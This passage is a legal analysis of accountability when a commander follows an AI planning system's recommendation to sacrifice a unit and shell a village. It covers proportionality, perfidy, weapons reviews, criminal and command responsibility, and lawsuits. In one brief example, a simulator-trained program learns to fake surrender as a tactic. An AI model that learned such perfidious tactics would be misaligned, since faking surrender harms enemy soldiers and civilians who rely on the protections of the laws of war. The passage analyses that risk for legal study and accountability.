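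She must also take precautions under Article 57, even if the expected harm is small. Her staff must do everything feasible to verify the targets, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and call off the shelling if it turns out to be unlawful. They must warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit it, and a warning might reveal to the enemy where the shells will land. But if her army still holds the village when she approves the plan, it may be able to move the people out before the enemy arrives. If engineers could gain the same 36 hours by blowing up the bridge, without any shelling, she would have a legal duty to consider that too.

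The remaining test is proportionality. A simple count of deaths shows that the plan has lost its advantage: 285 expected deaths among soldiers plus 25 among civilians makes 310, exactly the figure for the staff's plan. The law requires a different comparison, however, between the 25 civilian deaths and the military advantage of the shelling. It is unclear whether soldiers' lives saved are part of that advantage. Gisel sets out three views:

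- An attacker's own casualties have no place in the comparison, because counting them would erode the protection of civilians.
- They do belong in it, because an attack that costs an army fewer soldiers gives it a greater military advantage.
- They count only when troops face an actual or imminent attack, and not when a planner merely compares one method with a more dangerous alternative.

The average saving of 25 soldiers' lives comes from that kind of comparison between the system's plan and another plan, so only the second view would clearly let the commander count those lives.

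No formula fixes how many civilian deaths are excessive, and the precedents are few. Gisel gives these examples:

| Attack | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Bombarding a village because of a single sniper (military manual, Burundi) | Disproportionate |
| Attacking enemy forces in a village at an important crossroads (code of conduct, Canada) | Proportionate, even with civilian casualties |
| Shelling a football crowd of about 200 in Sarajevo, including off-duty soldiers (UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia) | Clearly excessive |
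| Bombing fuel tankers and Taliban leaders in Afghanistan (German federal prosecutor) | Not out of proportion, even if dozens of civilian casualties were expected |

The 2016 experts also discussed an imaginary raid on a fort where 30 to 40 enemy soldiers were resting. The attackers could not hold the fort for long, and the raid would cause a dozen civilian casualties. One expert saw no military advantage in it, another saw a small one, and some thought the advantage might be significant for a weak insurgent force. A commander who asked several lawyers about the 25 villagers might get equally varied answers.

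### Whether a later gain counts

Protocol I compares civilian harm with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". These words are hard to apply to a sacrifice because its gain comes later, if at all.

The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, as quoted by Gisel, holds that the advantage should be "substantial and relatively close" and would disregard advantages "which appear only in the long term". Britain's military manual likewise excludes "some pious hope" that an attack might improve the situation in the long term. Read this way, the rule would exclude much of what a commander hopes to gain from a sacrifice.

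Ten states, including Britain, Canada, France and Germany, declared when they ratified the Protocol that they would consider the advantage of an attack as a whole, not only of isolated parts. The Rome Statute goes further by referring to the "overall" advantage. A footnote in the ICC's Elements of Crimes, which help judges interpret the Statute, adds that the advantage need not be close to the target in time or place. The ICRC insisted during the negotiations that the word "overall" could not change existing law.

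These positions differ less than they seem to. The 1987 commentary calls the declarations redundant, because an attack coordinated across many places can only be judged as a whole. The standard example is from 1944, when the Allies bombed bridges, airfields and fuel dumps in the Pas de Calais to make the Germans expect a landing there instead of in Normandy. Each raid brought little military advantage in the Pas de Calais itself, but the deception greatly helped the later landing in Normandy.

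Deciding how much the "whole" includes is harder. One author whom Gisel cites would include the entire military campaign. The 2016 experts thought an attack had to remain an operation with defined limits. Some of them would count as the advantage only what the particular attack contributes to victory. They warned that if victory itself counted, people would probably think it outweighed any number of civilian deaths.

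Several experts cared less about timing than about causation. They considered the advantage direct even when an attack destroyed a weapon that the enemy was saving for later. A sacrifice often fails this test because it works only if the enemy reacts as predicted. One legal commentary defines "direct" as "without intervening condition or agency", and an enemy commander who decides to chase a retreating unit is an intervening agent. However, some experts accepted that provoking a hidden enemy into the open could be an advantage or even the aim of an operation. Their view fits the Pas de Calais example better, since that deception also depended on what the Germans decided to do.

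A low probability is less of an obstacle. Some of the experts would combine the size of an advantage with its likelihood. A 50% chance that an enemy commander is in a building increases the advantage of striking it, but less than if his presence were certain. A huge but extremely unlikely gain would not count at all. A rise of 15 percentage points in the chance of winning a campaign is not that remote, so the commander can't dismiss it merely because it is uncertain.

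### The village and the bridge

| Reading | What counts as the advantage of the shelling |
|---|---|
| The 1987 commentary | Enemy troops killed or delayed, and a crossing held for 36 hours |
| The ten states' declarations | The same, plus what those 36 hours contribute to the wider operation |
| The ICC's definition of the crime | Any military advantage the commander could foresee, even a distant one |

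On the first reading, the rise in the chance of winning the campaign is probably too remote to count. The remaining advantage is modest, because the staff's plan gives up the bridge at once and still gets nearly everyone out. Killing 25 civilians to hold a crossing the army has no known use for looks excessive.

The second reading allows the commander to count more as military advantage, provided she can say what the advantage is. If her staff could tell her that the delay would let two brigades reach prepared positions, the case would resemble the Canadian crossroads example, and the shelling might well be proportionate. But the system gives her only a number. Britain's manual requires an advantage to be "identifiable and quantifiable", and a rise from 55% to 70% quantifies the advantage without identifying it. Commentators cited by Gisel also think that those who plan an attack must be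 able to state its advantage clearly.

The law therefore seems to treat the soldiers and the civilians differently. The commander may leave a company at the bridge under a plan that nobody understands, but she probably may not kill 25 civilians on that basis alone. This conclusion is uncertain because the requirement to articulate the advantage comes from manuals and commentators, not the text of Protocol I. One of the 2016 experts thought that "concrete" required "some evidence" that the attack would achieve its purpose. A defender of the plan could argue that a long record of accurate forecasts is such evidence, though the argument would be weaker if those forecasts were about fuel deliveries.

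A conviction at the ICC would be harder to obtain. The Rome Statute requires "clearly excessive" harm, while the Protocol requires only "excessive" harm. The commander could also rely on a distant advantage if she had foreseen it. An attack can therefore be unlawful without being a crime under the Statute.

The commander should assess the harm to civilians when she approves the plan, because she knows then that it includes shelling the village. If she waits until the shelling begins, she might try to justify it as protecting soldiers under attack, and the experts regarded the advantage of such supporting fire as high by definition. That argument would be circular, because the company is in danger only because her plan put it there. If the argument were accepted, a commander could make almost any shelling look valuable by first placing her own soldiers at risk.

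Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany have explored stricter rules for strikes that rely on decision-support systems. One possibility is to presume a strike illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. If the threshold were 20 deaths, the commander would have to justify the shelling, and she would have little to offer if the plan came without reasons. Lawyers would first have to decide whether such a rule applied, since the system chose the bridge plan but gunners might choose the individual targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that stricter limits could encourage defenders to place more soldiers among civilians.

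### The reasonable commander

Courts judge a commander's decision by the information available when she made it. The classic case is that of the German general Lothar Rendulic, whose troops destroyed much of northern Norway in 1944 and forced out its people because he expected a Soviet pursuit, which never came. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg found that the destruction had been unnecessary, but that the situation as it appeared to him could have led him to honestly conclude otherwise. It acquitted him on that charge and convicted him of other crimes. Under today's rules, an occupying army that destroyed food supplies in this way could not use the exception for national territory.

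The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later applied a more objective test to Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. Its judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in his position, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A commander could not meet this test just by trusting a machine honestly, if that trust was unreasonable.

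Whether a commander uses the system reasonably depends on what else she could find out. If exercises had shown that the system overestimates its recommended plans by about five percentage points, she would have to allow for that. If an available drone could check within an hour whether the village was full of refugees, she would have to send it. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, states that users must not rely solely on a system's output for a legal assessment. It also recommends "tactical patience", which can mean slowing down parts of the planning to leave time for thought. The commander at the bridge has hours, so she would find it hard to excuse skipping a check that would take her staff ten minutes.

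The outcome doesn't determine whether she acted lawfully. She may have acted reasonably even if the campaign fails. If the company holds and the campaign succeeds, the shelling may still have been unlawful because she had no good reason to expect an advantage that justified the civilian deaths.

The test assumes that competent officers would broadly agree, but Gisel notes research in which people with military expertise reacted very differently to similar scenarios. Officers' views also depend on the habits of their profession, so planning software could weaken the test further. If every headquarters routinely followed the software, doing so would start to look reasonable whether or not its forecasts were reliable. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns of a decline in which states accept less human judgement and "treat probabilistic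 outputs as substitutes for legal assessment".

Software can also make the test more demanding. In *Deciding under algorithms*, Geairon (2026) argues that decision-support systems don't change the rules on attacks but do change what commanders can foresee. If the system could have estimated how many people were still in the village, a commander who never checked would struggle to argue that their deaths were unforeseeable.

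The state's obligations are separate from the commander's criminal liability. The 2016 experts thought that putting an inexperienced officer in charge does not necessarily relieve a state of responsibility for an unlawful attack. The same reasoning would apply to an army that gave a competent officer an untested system.

### Bait, feints and perfidy

Many sacrifices are meant to deceive. Article 37 of Protocol I permits ruses, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. It forbids perfidy, which is killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely leading him to believe that the law entitles him to protection or requires him to protect someone else.

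| Lawful ruse | Perfidy |
|---|---|
| Leaving a weak company as bait for an ambush | Having the company pretend to surrender and then open fire |
| Pretending to retreat | Pretending to be wounded so that the enemy comes close enough to shoot |
| Using dummy tanks and false radio messages | Disguising the ambush party as civilians |

The ban matters because soldiers will stop accepting surrenders if surrenders are often traps. A program trained in a simulator without this rule could learn that the enemy stops firing when troops raise their hands, and use this as a tactic. Its training would not discourage this unless the simulator also modelled the harm to later surrenders. Staff should easily spot an order to fake a surrender, but they might miss the problem in a plan that only had a unit wear civilian clothes on a particular road.

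Article 37 protects the enemy's trust, not that of the commander's own soldiers. London did not commit perfidy when it told Nicholson that a division was marching to help him at Calais. Article 37 also would not apply if a commander lied to the company at the bridge that relief was coming.

### Whether planning software needs a legal review

Article 36 of Protocol I obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The Protocol does not define these terms, so it is unclear whether they cover planning software. A review could catch software that recommends perfidy or the use of human shields before an army relies on it.

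Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, follows a common definition in which a "means" of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. This definition includes target-selection systems such as Lavender, even if people make the final decision, but excludes software that only maps terrain or helps ships and aircraft navigate. A "method" is a general way of using weapons, such as high-altitude bombing, and not the specific tactics troops use on the battlefield.

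By these definitions, a planning program that assigns artillery to the village probably needs a review, but one that only recommends which company should stay behind probably doesn't, because it neither selects targets nor introduces a new method. In practice, the same program may assign artillery and recommend who stays behind.

The ICRC takes a broader view. In its 2025 submission, it notes that decision-support systems can recommend strategy and troop movements. It says states must review any system that forms part of a weapon system or of the process in which they expect to use a weapon system. That could cover most planning systems, since nearly every battle plan involves weapons. The ICRC recommends reviewing all other systems involved in decisions to use force, at least as good practice. In June 2026, it again listed legal reviews among its key measures for these systems, along with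 rigorous testing and user training.

States do much less. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct such reviews. The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems as a matter of policy, but it doesn't accept that customary law requires this, and it doesn't review means and methods more generally. Israel calls legal reviews the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but it isn't bound by Article 36. The Netherlands and Switzerland would review a targeting sensor together with the missile that depends on it. That principle could extend to software built into a weapon, but it offers little guidance on a planner that runs at headquarters.

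Another disagreement is over when an updated system needs a new review. Some states and scholars want reviews to continue throughout a system's life. Buchan thinks only a material change requires a new one, while the ICRC wants an updated review whenever an army uses a system in a new way or modifies how it works. If developers retrained a planner every week during a war, reviewers would have to decide each time whether its recommendations had changed enough to matter.

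Reviewers may also be unable to explain good test results. Buchan warns that if nobody can explain how a system distinguishes civilians from combatants, its good record may be due to "more luck than judgement". The reviewers might then limit the system to stable and predictable environments, which would rule out most situations in which a commander would consider a sacrifice.

Even a thorough review would not check how much weight a system gives to the lives of the company at the bridge, which is what matters most to those soldiers. Reviewers check whether a system's use would break international law, and no rule of that law sets how much weight a commander must give her own soldiers' lives. A planning system that gave those lives no weight could therefore pass.

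## Legal texts and judgments: who answers for a sacrifice that fails

Suppose the commander approves the system's plan, the enemy overruns the company at the bridge after 20 hours, and the campaign fails anyway. If the shelling of the village broke the law of armed conflict, a criminal court might try her. Ordering her own soldiers to hold a position is not a war crime, even if it ends badly, so her superiors, military courts, inquiries and perhaps the civil courts would deal with their deaths.

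### What a criminal court would have to prove

Article 25 of the International Criminal Court's Rome Statute lists the ways a person can take part in a crime. Someone who orders an unlawful attack is liable for it, as is someone who commits a crime through another person, even an innocent one. The commander therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that her gunners believed the order was lawful. Blaming the software wouldn't help her either. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, regards an AI system as a tool, so a person who uses one to commit a crime is a direct perpetrator, much as if she had pulled a trigger.

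The harder question is what she knew. Unless another rule applies, Article 30 requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Carelessness does not meet this standard. Some other courts have accepted recklessness, which means seeing a serious and unjustified risk and going ahead anyway. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did so for the crime of attacking civilians, following the ICRC's commentary on Protocol I, which excludes ordinary negligence.

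Suppose the system identifies a barn in the village as an enemy command post and the commander orders her guns to destroy it, but only villagers were sheltering there.

| What the commander knew | Likely result at the ICC | Likely result where recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Scouts had told her that only villagers were inside | Guilty | Guilty |
| Scouts had warned that it might be a shelter, and she didn't check | Not guilty | Guilty |
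| She trusted the system and never considered that it might be wrong | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The last two rows show a bad incentive, because a commander who asks no questions is safer from conviction than one who asks, gets a worrying answer and fires anyway. Article 32 excuses a mistake of fact if it removes the required intent or knowledge, and doesn't require the mistake to be reasonable. But judges can infer knowledge from the circumstances, so a commander who had seen the system make the same error five times would struggle to persuade them that she suspected nothing.

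Shelling the enemy troops in the village raises a different problem, because the plan predicts 25 civilian deaths. She therefore knows about the deaths in advance, but the crime of a disproportionate attack also requires her to know that the harm would be clearly excessive. The ICC's Elements of Crimes require her to have made that value judgement herself. If she honestly believed that a rise of 15 percentage points in the chance of success was worth 25 civilian lives, a prosecution would probably fail, even if her only reason for believing in the rise was the AI's estimate.

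She could not claim that she was following orders, because Article 33 allows that defence only for orders from a government or a superior, and a program is neither. Her position would change if her superiors had ordered her to adopt whatever the system recommended, as a strict duty to comply would require. She could then try to meet the article's conditions by showing that she was legally bound to obey, that she did not know the order was unlawful, and that it was not manifestly unlawful.

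### Command responsibility

A commander can also be guilty of crimes she neither ordered nor wanted. The best-known precedent is the trial of Tomoyuki Yamashita, who took command of Japan's army in the Philippines in October 1944. Over the next few months, Japanese troops killed tens of thousands of civilians, many of them in Manila. An American military commission convicted Yamashita of failing to control his troops, although the prosecution had no proof that he had ordered the killings and he denied knowing of them. The US Supreme Court declined to intervene, and the Americans hanged him in February 1946. Justice Frank Murphy pointed out in a dissent that American forces had done everything they could to wreck Yamashita's communications and were now punishing him for losing control.

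The Yamashita judgment, read broadly, makes a commander answerable for almost anything her troops do. A tribunal at Nuremberg took a narrower view in 1948 in the High Command case, a trial of senior German officers, holding that rank alone did not make an officer guilty. Either the crime had to be traceable to the officer personally, or his failure to supervise had to amount to criminal negligence, which the judges described as a "wanton, immoral disregard" of what subordinates were doing.

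Protocol I turned the principle into treaty law in 1977. Article 87 obliges commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches by people under their control. Article 86 makes superiors liable for failing to take all feasible measures to stop or punish a breach if they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that it was happening or about to happen. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies a similar rule to military commanders who "should have known" of their forces' crimes. It is more lenient towards civilian superiors, who are liable only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them.

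The Bemba case shows how hard it can be to prove that a commander did too little. Jean-Pierre Bemba led a Congolese armed movement whose troops murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The International Criminal Court convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years, but its appeal judges reversed the conviction two years later by three votes to two. The court's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018) lists seven errors in the trial judges' assessment of his measures, including underestimating the difficulty of investigating crimes from another country and faulting him because the inquiries he set up achieved little. The two dissenting judges thought the majority had accepted his excuses uncritically.

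Sadat (2019) writes that the separate opinions in *Prosecutor v. Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* created "considerable confusion" about the law. The majority's reasoning about results is the most relevant part for a commander who uses software. It suggests that if she orders her staff to check the system's targets and they do it badly, a court shouldn't blame her for the poor checks alone.

### Why the doctrine fits software badly

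Command responsibility requires a subordinate who has committed a crime. Coco explains that a program can't be that subordinate, because it has no criminal intent and controlling an algorithm is different from controlling people. The ICC can convict a commander who negligently ignores reports that her gunners are massacring villagers, because she should have known about the crime. But if she negligently ignores reports that an AI system mistakes shelters for command posts, and villagers die because of it, there may be no crime to charge anyone with.

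The doctrine still covers people who misuse software. If targeting officers knowingly entered false data to get strikes approved, and the commander should have known, she could be liable for their crimes. But if the officers, like the commander, were only careless, as the reports about the school in Minab suggest, a whole headquarters can cause a disaster without anyone having the intent the ICC requires.

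Coco discusses several ways to close this gap. Some scholars already treat command responsibility as a separate offence of neglecting one's duty, and lawmakers could extend that duty to harm done through AI. They could also make negligence enough for conviction, or impose strict liability, which requires no fault. The legal scholar Christine Carpenter has suggested strict liability for AI-enabled attacks that are "ultrahazardous". The main objection, from Chatham House, is that "international crime" is too grave a label for people who were not at fault. *Constructing "Electronic Liability" for International Crimes* (Swart, 2023) makes a more radical proposal to hold the machine itself liable. Coco replies that punishment means nothing to something that can't suffer or feel guilt.

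A separate offence of neglect looks the most promising. It would punish a commander who never asked whether the system was reliable, without treating her like a murderer. It would not punish a commander who made every check she could, whereas strict liability would convict both. None of these changes would give the families of the soldiers at the bridge a legal remedy, because their deaths involved no war crime.

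### Lawful orders that end in disaster

The quickest consequence for a commander whose lawful sacrifice fails is losing her command. Her superiors can remove her because they have lost confidence in her, without proving that she did anything wrong. Removal may not be much of a punishment. After the American defeat at Kasserine Pass in Tunisia in 1943, General Dwight Eisenhower replaced the corps commander, Lloyd Fredendall, who went home to run a training command and received a promotion.

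A military charge requires more. American military law punishes dereliction of duty, which includes neglecting a known duty. An officer who genuinely tried but lacked the ability is not derelict. British law has a similar offence of performing a duty negligently. A graver American offence, misbehaviour before the enemy, covers an officer who shamefully abandons a place she has a duty to defend, or endangers her unit through neglect. In principle, prosecutors could use it against a commander who gave up a town or a company without reading the warnings on her screen.

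Such prosecutions are rare, and the case of Captain Charles McVay helps explain why they are controversial. A Japanese submarine sank McVay's cruiser, the USS *Indianapolis*, in July 1945, and nearly 900 men died. A court-martial convicted him of endangering the ship by failing to steer a zigzag course, although the submarine's commander testified that zigzagging would have made no difference. Congress passed a resolution clearing McVay in 2000, long after his death. A commander who skips a recommended check could likewise be convicted even if the check would not have saved anyone.

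Inquiries can also disagree about the same facts. In July 2008, insurgents attacked a half-built American outpost at Wanat in Afghanistan and killed nine soldiers. The Army's first investigation led to no punishment. The father of a lieutenant who died there pressed for another, which led to reprimands for three officers in the chain of command. In 2010 a general reviewed the evidence and withdrew all three reprimands. Investigators had the whole plan in ordinary military language and could question the people who made it, but they still disagreed about whether anyone had been negligent. They would have even less evidence to judge by if nobody had understood the plan.

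### When families can sue

Whether relatives can sue the government depends heavily on the country. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered claims over British deaths and injuries in Iraq. Some soldiers had died when roadside bombs hit their lightly armoured Land Rovers. Others had been killed or injured when one British tank fired on another, and the claimants argued that better recognition equipment and training would have prevented this.

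The ministry relied on combat immunity, the rule that the government owes no duty of care for what happens in battle. By four votes to three, the court let the claims go to trial. It limited the immunity to active operations, so earlier decisions about equipment and training were not automatically covered. It also held that soldiers serving abroad keep their right to life under the European Convention on Human Rights, but warned judges not to impose unrealistic demands on military planning. The court did not decide whether the ministry had been negligent. In 2017 the defence secretary apologised to families of soldiers killed in the Land Rovers.

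The Overseas Operations Act 2021 has since made late claims harder. It generally prevents courts from hearing claims for death or injury in operations abroad more than six years after the event, or after the claimant learned the relevant facts. In 2016 the ministry had proposed widening combat immunity by law and paying no-fault compensation in return, but the Act did not adopt that proposal.

American soldiers have far fewer rights to sue. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court ruled that they can't sue the federal government for injuries that arise from their service, and lower courts apply the same bar to claims by their families. Since 2019, Congress has let service members seek compensation for medical malpractice from the Department of Defense, but not in court. The Supreme Court declined to reconsider *Feres* in 2025, over a dissent by Justice Clarence Thomas. Even if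 the Court overturned *Feres*, a separate law bars claims arising from combat in wartime, which would clearly include claims over the stand at the bridge.

The British distinction matters for machine advice. A judge would very probably treat the order to hold the bridge as a battlefield decision and reject a claim about it. But the ministry would have chosen the planning system, tested it and trained officers to use it long before the battle. If it knew that the system overestimated its recommended plans' chances of success by five percentage points and told nobody, the families would have a claim much like the one about the tanks.

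### Whether approval moves the blame

Simpson thinks responsibility should move in that direction. In his view, those who tested a system and approved it for use must establish how reliable it is. If a commander uses it as they directed, he says, she is "absolved from blame for the consequences". He applies this to both ordinary and strange recommendations, and adds that she loses any claim to praise when they succeed.

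He argues partly from speed. He imagines an operator who holds down a button while a defensive weapon engages 1,000 incoming targets within five seconds. The operator is in the loop but cannot judge each shot, so an army that held her liable for a mistake would be exploiting her. That seems right, but the argument applies poorly to the bridge, where the commander has hours to question the plan and can reject it.

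The law of armed conflict gives Simpson's claim little support where civilians are at risk. Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to verify targets and take precautions, and approval by a testing office does not discharge that duty. A court would also ask whether the commander made reasonable use of the information she had. The High Command case gives his claim some support, because the Nuremberg judges let field commanders assume that their superiors had checked an order's legality unless it was obviously criminal. But their reasoning concerned orders from superiors, and a commander is free to refuse a recommendation.

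His claim comes closer to existing law when the only victims are the commander's own soldiers. A charge of dereliction depends on what her duty was, and the instructions for an approved system would help define it. A commander who followed them would have a strong defence, but that defence depends largely on how the approvers word the instructions. If they write that users "remain responsible for verifying all outputs", almost any failure becomes the commander's fault, and the approvers have an obvious interest in that result.

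An inquiry may blame people for relying on someone else's bad forecast. In October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise after Israeli military intelligence had judged war unlikely. The Agranat Commission recommended removing the head of military intelligence, who was responsible for the forecast, but it also blamed the chief of staff, David Elazar, for accepting the forecast and failing to prepare. Elazar resigned. The commission cleared the prime minister and the defence minister of direct responsibility. A commission investigating the bridge could likewise blame both the approvers and the commander.

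Moving responsibility to institutions can also make everyone less careful. Suppose four offices review a planning system, and each has a 60% chance of finding a particular flaw if it works as carefully as it would alone. The flaw gets past all four about 3% of the time. If each office relaxes because three others are checking, and its chance falls to 20%, the flaw gets through 41% of the time, about as often as it would with one careful office.

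### The responsibility gap

Simpson is partly answering an older argument. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. When a machine learns from experience, its makers and users are increasingly unable to do so, and he concluded that nobody is responsible for some of the harm it causes. Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). The programmer may have warned that the weapon could behave unexpectedly, the commander did not choose the particular target, and the machine can't be punished. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

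At the bridge, however, the commander did choose. She knew which company would stay and roughly how many of its members would die, but she couldn't know whether their deaths would help. Commanders have often been in that position, and no one took it to mean that nobody was responsible for the order.

Unpredictability is also a weaker excuse than Matthias suggests. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that under negligence law a person must have been able to foresee the kind of harm, but not exactly how it would happen. An army that buys a planning system knows that the system will sometimes misjudge the enemy. The army can't predict which forecast will be wrong, but it can limit what the system may recommend, train staff to test the system's assumptions and tell them its error rate. If it does none of this, it is at fault in the ordinary way.

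Simpson holds that some person or organisation is always responsible, in that they have to answer for what happened, but that sometimes no one deserves blame, because the risk was worth taking and the outcome was a tragedy. This is persuasive when everyone examined the sacrifice carefully, but an institution that examined very little could also use it to avoid blame.

The more practical difficulty is what Coco calls the "problem of many hands". Programmers, testers, officials, staff and the commander may each contribute a little to the failure. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) recommends treating such failures as linked errors by people and machines in one system. This describes Minab well, where the database was out of date, warnings went unheeded and a recommendation was trusted too much. The approach is good for finding out what to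 fix, but criminal courts still have to judge one person at a time, and several people who were each slightly careless may all go free.

### The state and the supplier

States have a harder time avoiding responsibility than individuals do. Article 91 of Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of its armed forces and requires it to pay compensation for violations where appropriate. A claimant generally doesn't need to show that any individual intended the harm. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* notes that scholars have studied state responsibility less than individual guilt, and argues that it is important to accountability for military AI.

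State responsibility is hard to enforce. The International Court of Justice can hear a case between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and many governments at war have not. A state is also responsible mainly to other states, so it could have to pay for foreign villagers killed by unlawful shelling but not for its own soldiers, whose families depend on national law or, in Europe, on human rights law.

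The ICC can't try the company that supplied the system, because Article 25 limits its jurisdiction to natural persons. It could try an executive or engineer who helped to commit a crime. Aiding and abetting requires that the helper acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and a supplier can usually reply that they acted to earn money. Another part of Article 25 covers people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group, knowing that the group intends to commit it. Rethinking SLIC's *An arms trade case at the International Criminal Court* suggests that prosecutors of arms suppliers would therefore rely on knowledge instead of purpose. Coco's example is a technology supplier who maintains an AI system for a client despite knowing that the client plans to use it for crimes. Both routes require a crime by human beings, so neither covers a supplier whose software gave bad advice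 to an honest commander.

Relatives of dead soldiers might sue the company instead, but in the United States they would face another obstacle. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine pilot who drowned after a helicopter crash. The Supreme Court ruled that military contractors are not liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. Under *Boyle* and *Feres* together, official approval can protect the company while the government remains immune. The defence may be weaker for planning software, since a supplier that retrains its system every week may find it hard to prove that the version used at the bridge matched what the government had approved.

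Suppliers of such systems also stay involved after the sale. *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, expects many products to need constant monitoring and updates during use. Armed forces that lack the expertise to run them will depend on the supplier's advice. If the supplier's engineer told the staff on the morning of the decision that the system's estimates were sound, investigators would want to question that engineer as closely as any officer.

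Most of the current effort goes into preventing failures by design. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, published the *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines. In *Collaboration without over-reliance*, a post on the ICRC's law blog, Bruun and Goussac (2026) accept that companies should consider the law when they design military AI, but warn states against relying too much on companies to make it lawful. That warning bears on Simpson's argument. If officials approve a system mainly because its maker vouches for it, the responsibility that has moved from the commander to the officials will tend to move again, to a company with only limited legal duties.

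### After the bridge

In the bridge example, the possible consequences would be roughly these:

| | If the order was lawful but the plan failed | If the shelling was also unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Dismissal, or a charge of dereliction if she skipped a required check | Criminal trial, depending on what she knew |
| Staff officer who hid a warning from her | Dismissal or a military charge | Criminal trial if the officer knew what the attack would do |
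| Officials who approved the system | Criticism or dismissal after an inquiry | Criminal trial only in extreme cases, such as knowingly assisting the crime |
| Supplier | Lawsuit, with a strong defence in the United States | Trial of individual employees who knowingly helped |
| State | Lawsuit in Britain over testing or training, but not in the United States | Duty to compensate, if the victims are foreign |

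Which of these happened would depend largely on the evidence that survived. Investigators would need answers to at least five questions:

| Question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| What did the system advise? | The recommendation, every option it ranked, and the estimates for each |
| Why might it have been wrong? | A saved copy of that version, with its settings and the data it used |
| Did she use it as directed? | The approval, its conditions, and any known faults |
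| Who had doubts? | Each objection, with the time, the name and what anyone did about it |
| Why did she agree? | Her reasons, in her own words, and how long she had to decide |

A saved copy would let investigators test the advice as well as read it. They could correct the number of missiles the company had, run the system again and see whether it still recommended the stand. If it did, the wrong number probably made no difference. If the system is a language model, they would have to repeat the run several times, because it can give different answers to the same question. The army should keep its own copy, since a supplier facing a lawsuit would otherwise control the main evidence.

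Blycha and colleagues, writing about AI agents in general, explain that current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to act but not who is legally responsible for it. At the bridge, a technical log might show that somebody pressed "approve" at 04:10, but not whether the commander had read the plan, or whether an engineer had told her ten minutes earlier that the river was shallow enough for the enemy to wade across.

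Staff may keep their doubts to themselves if they expect every note to end up in court. An army could reduce this risk by promising not to discipline anyone for an objection that turns out to be wrong. The commander needs a similar assurance about refusing the system's advice, or the record will push her towards approving whatever the system recommends. She should dictate her reasons before the company takes up its position, even if she has time for only two or three sentences. An account she writes after the company is destroyed will be much weaker evidence, because by then she will know what she has to defend.
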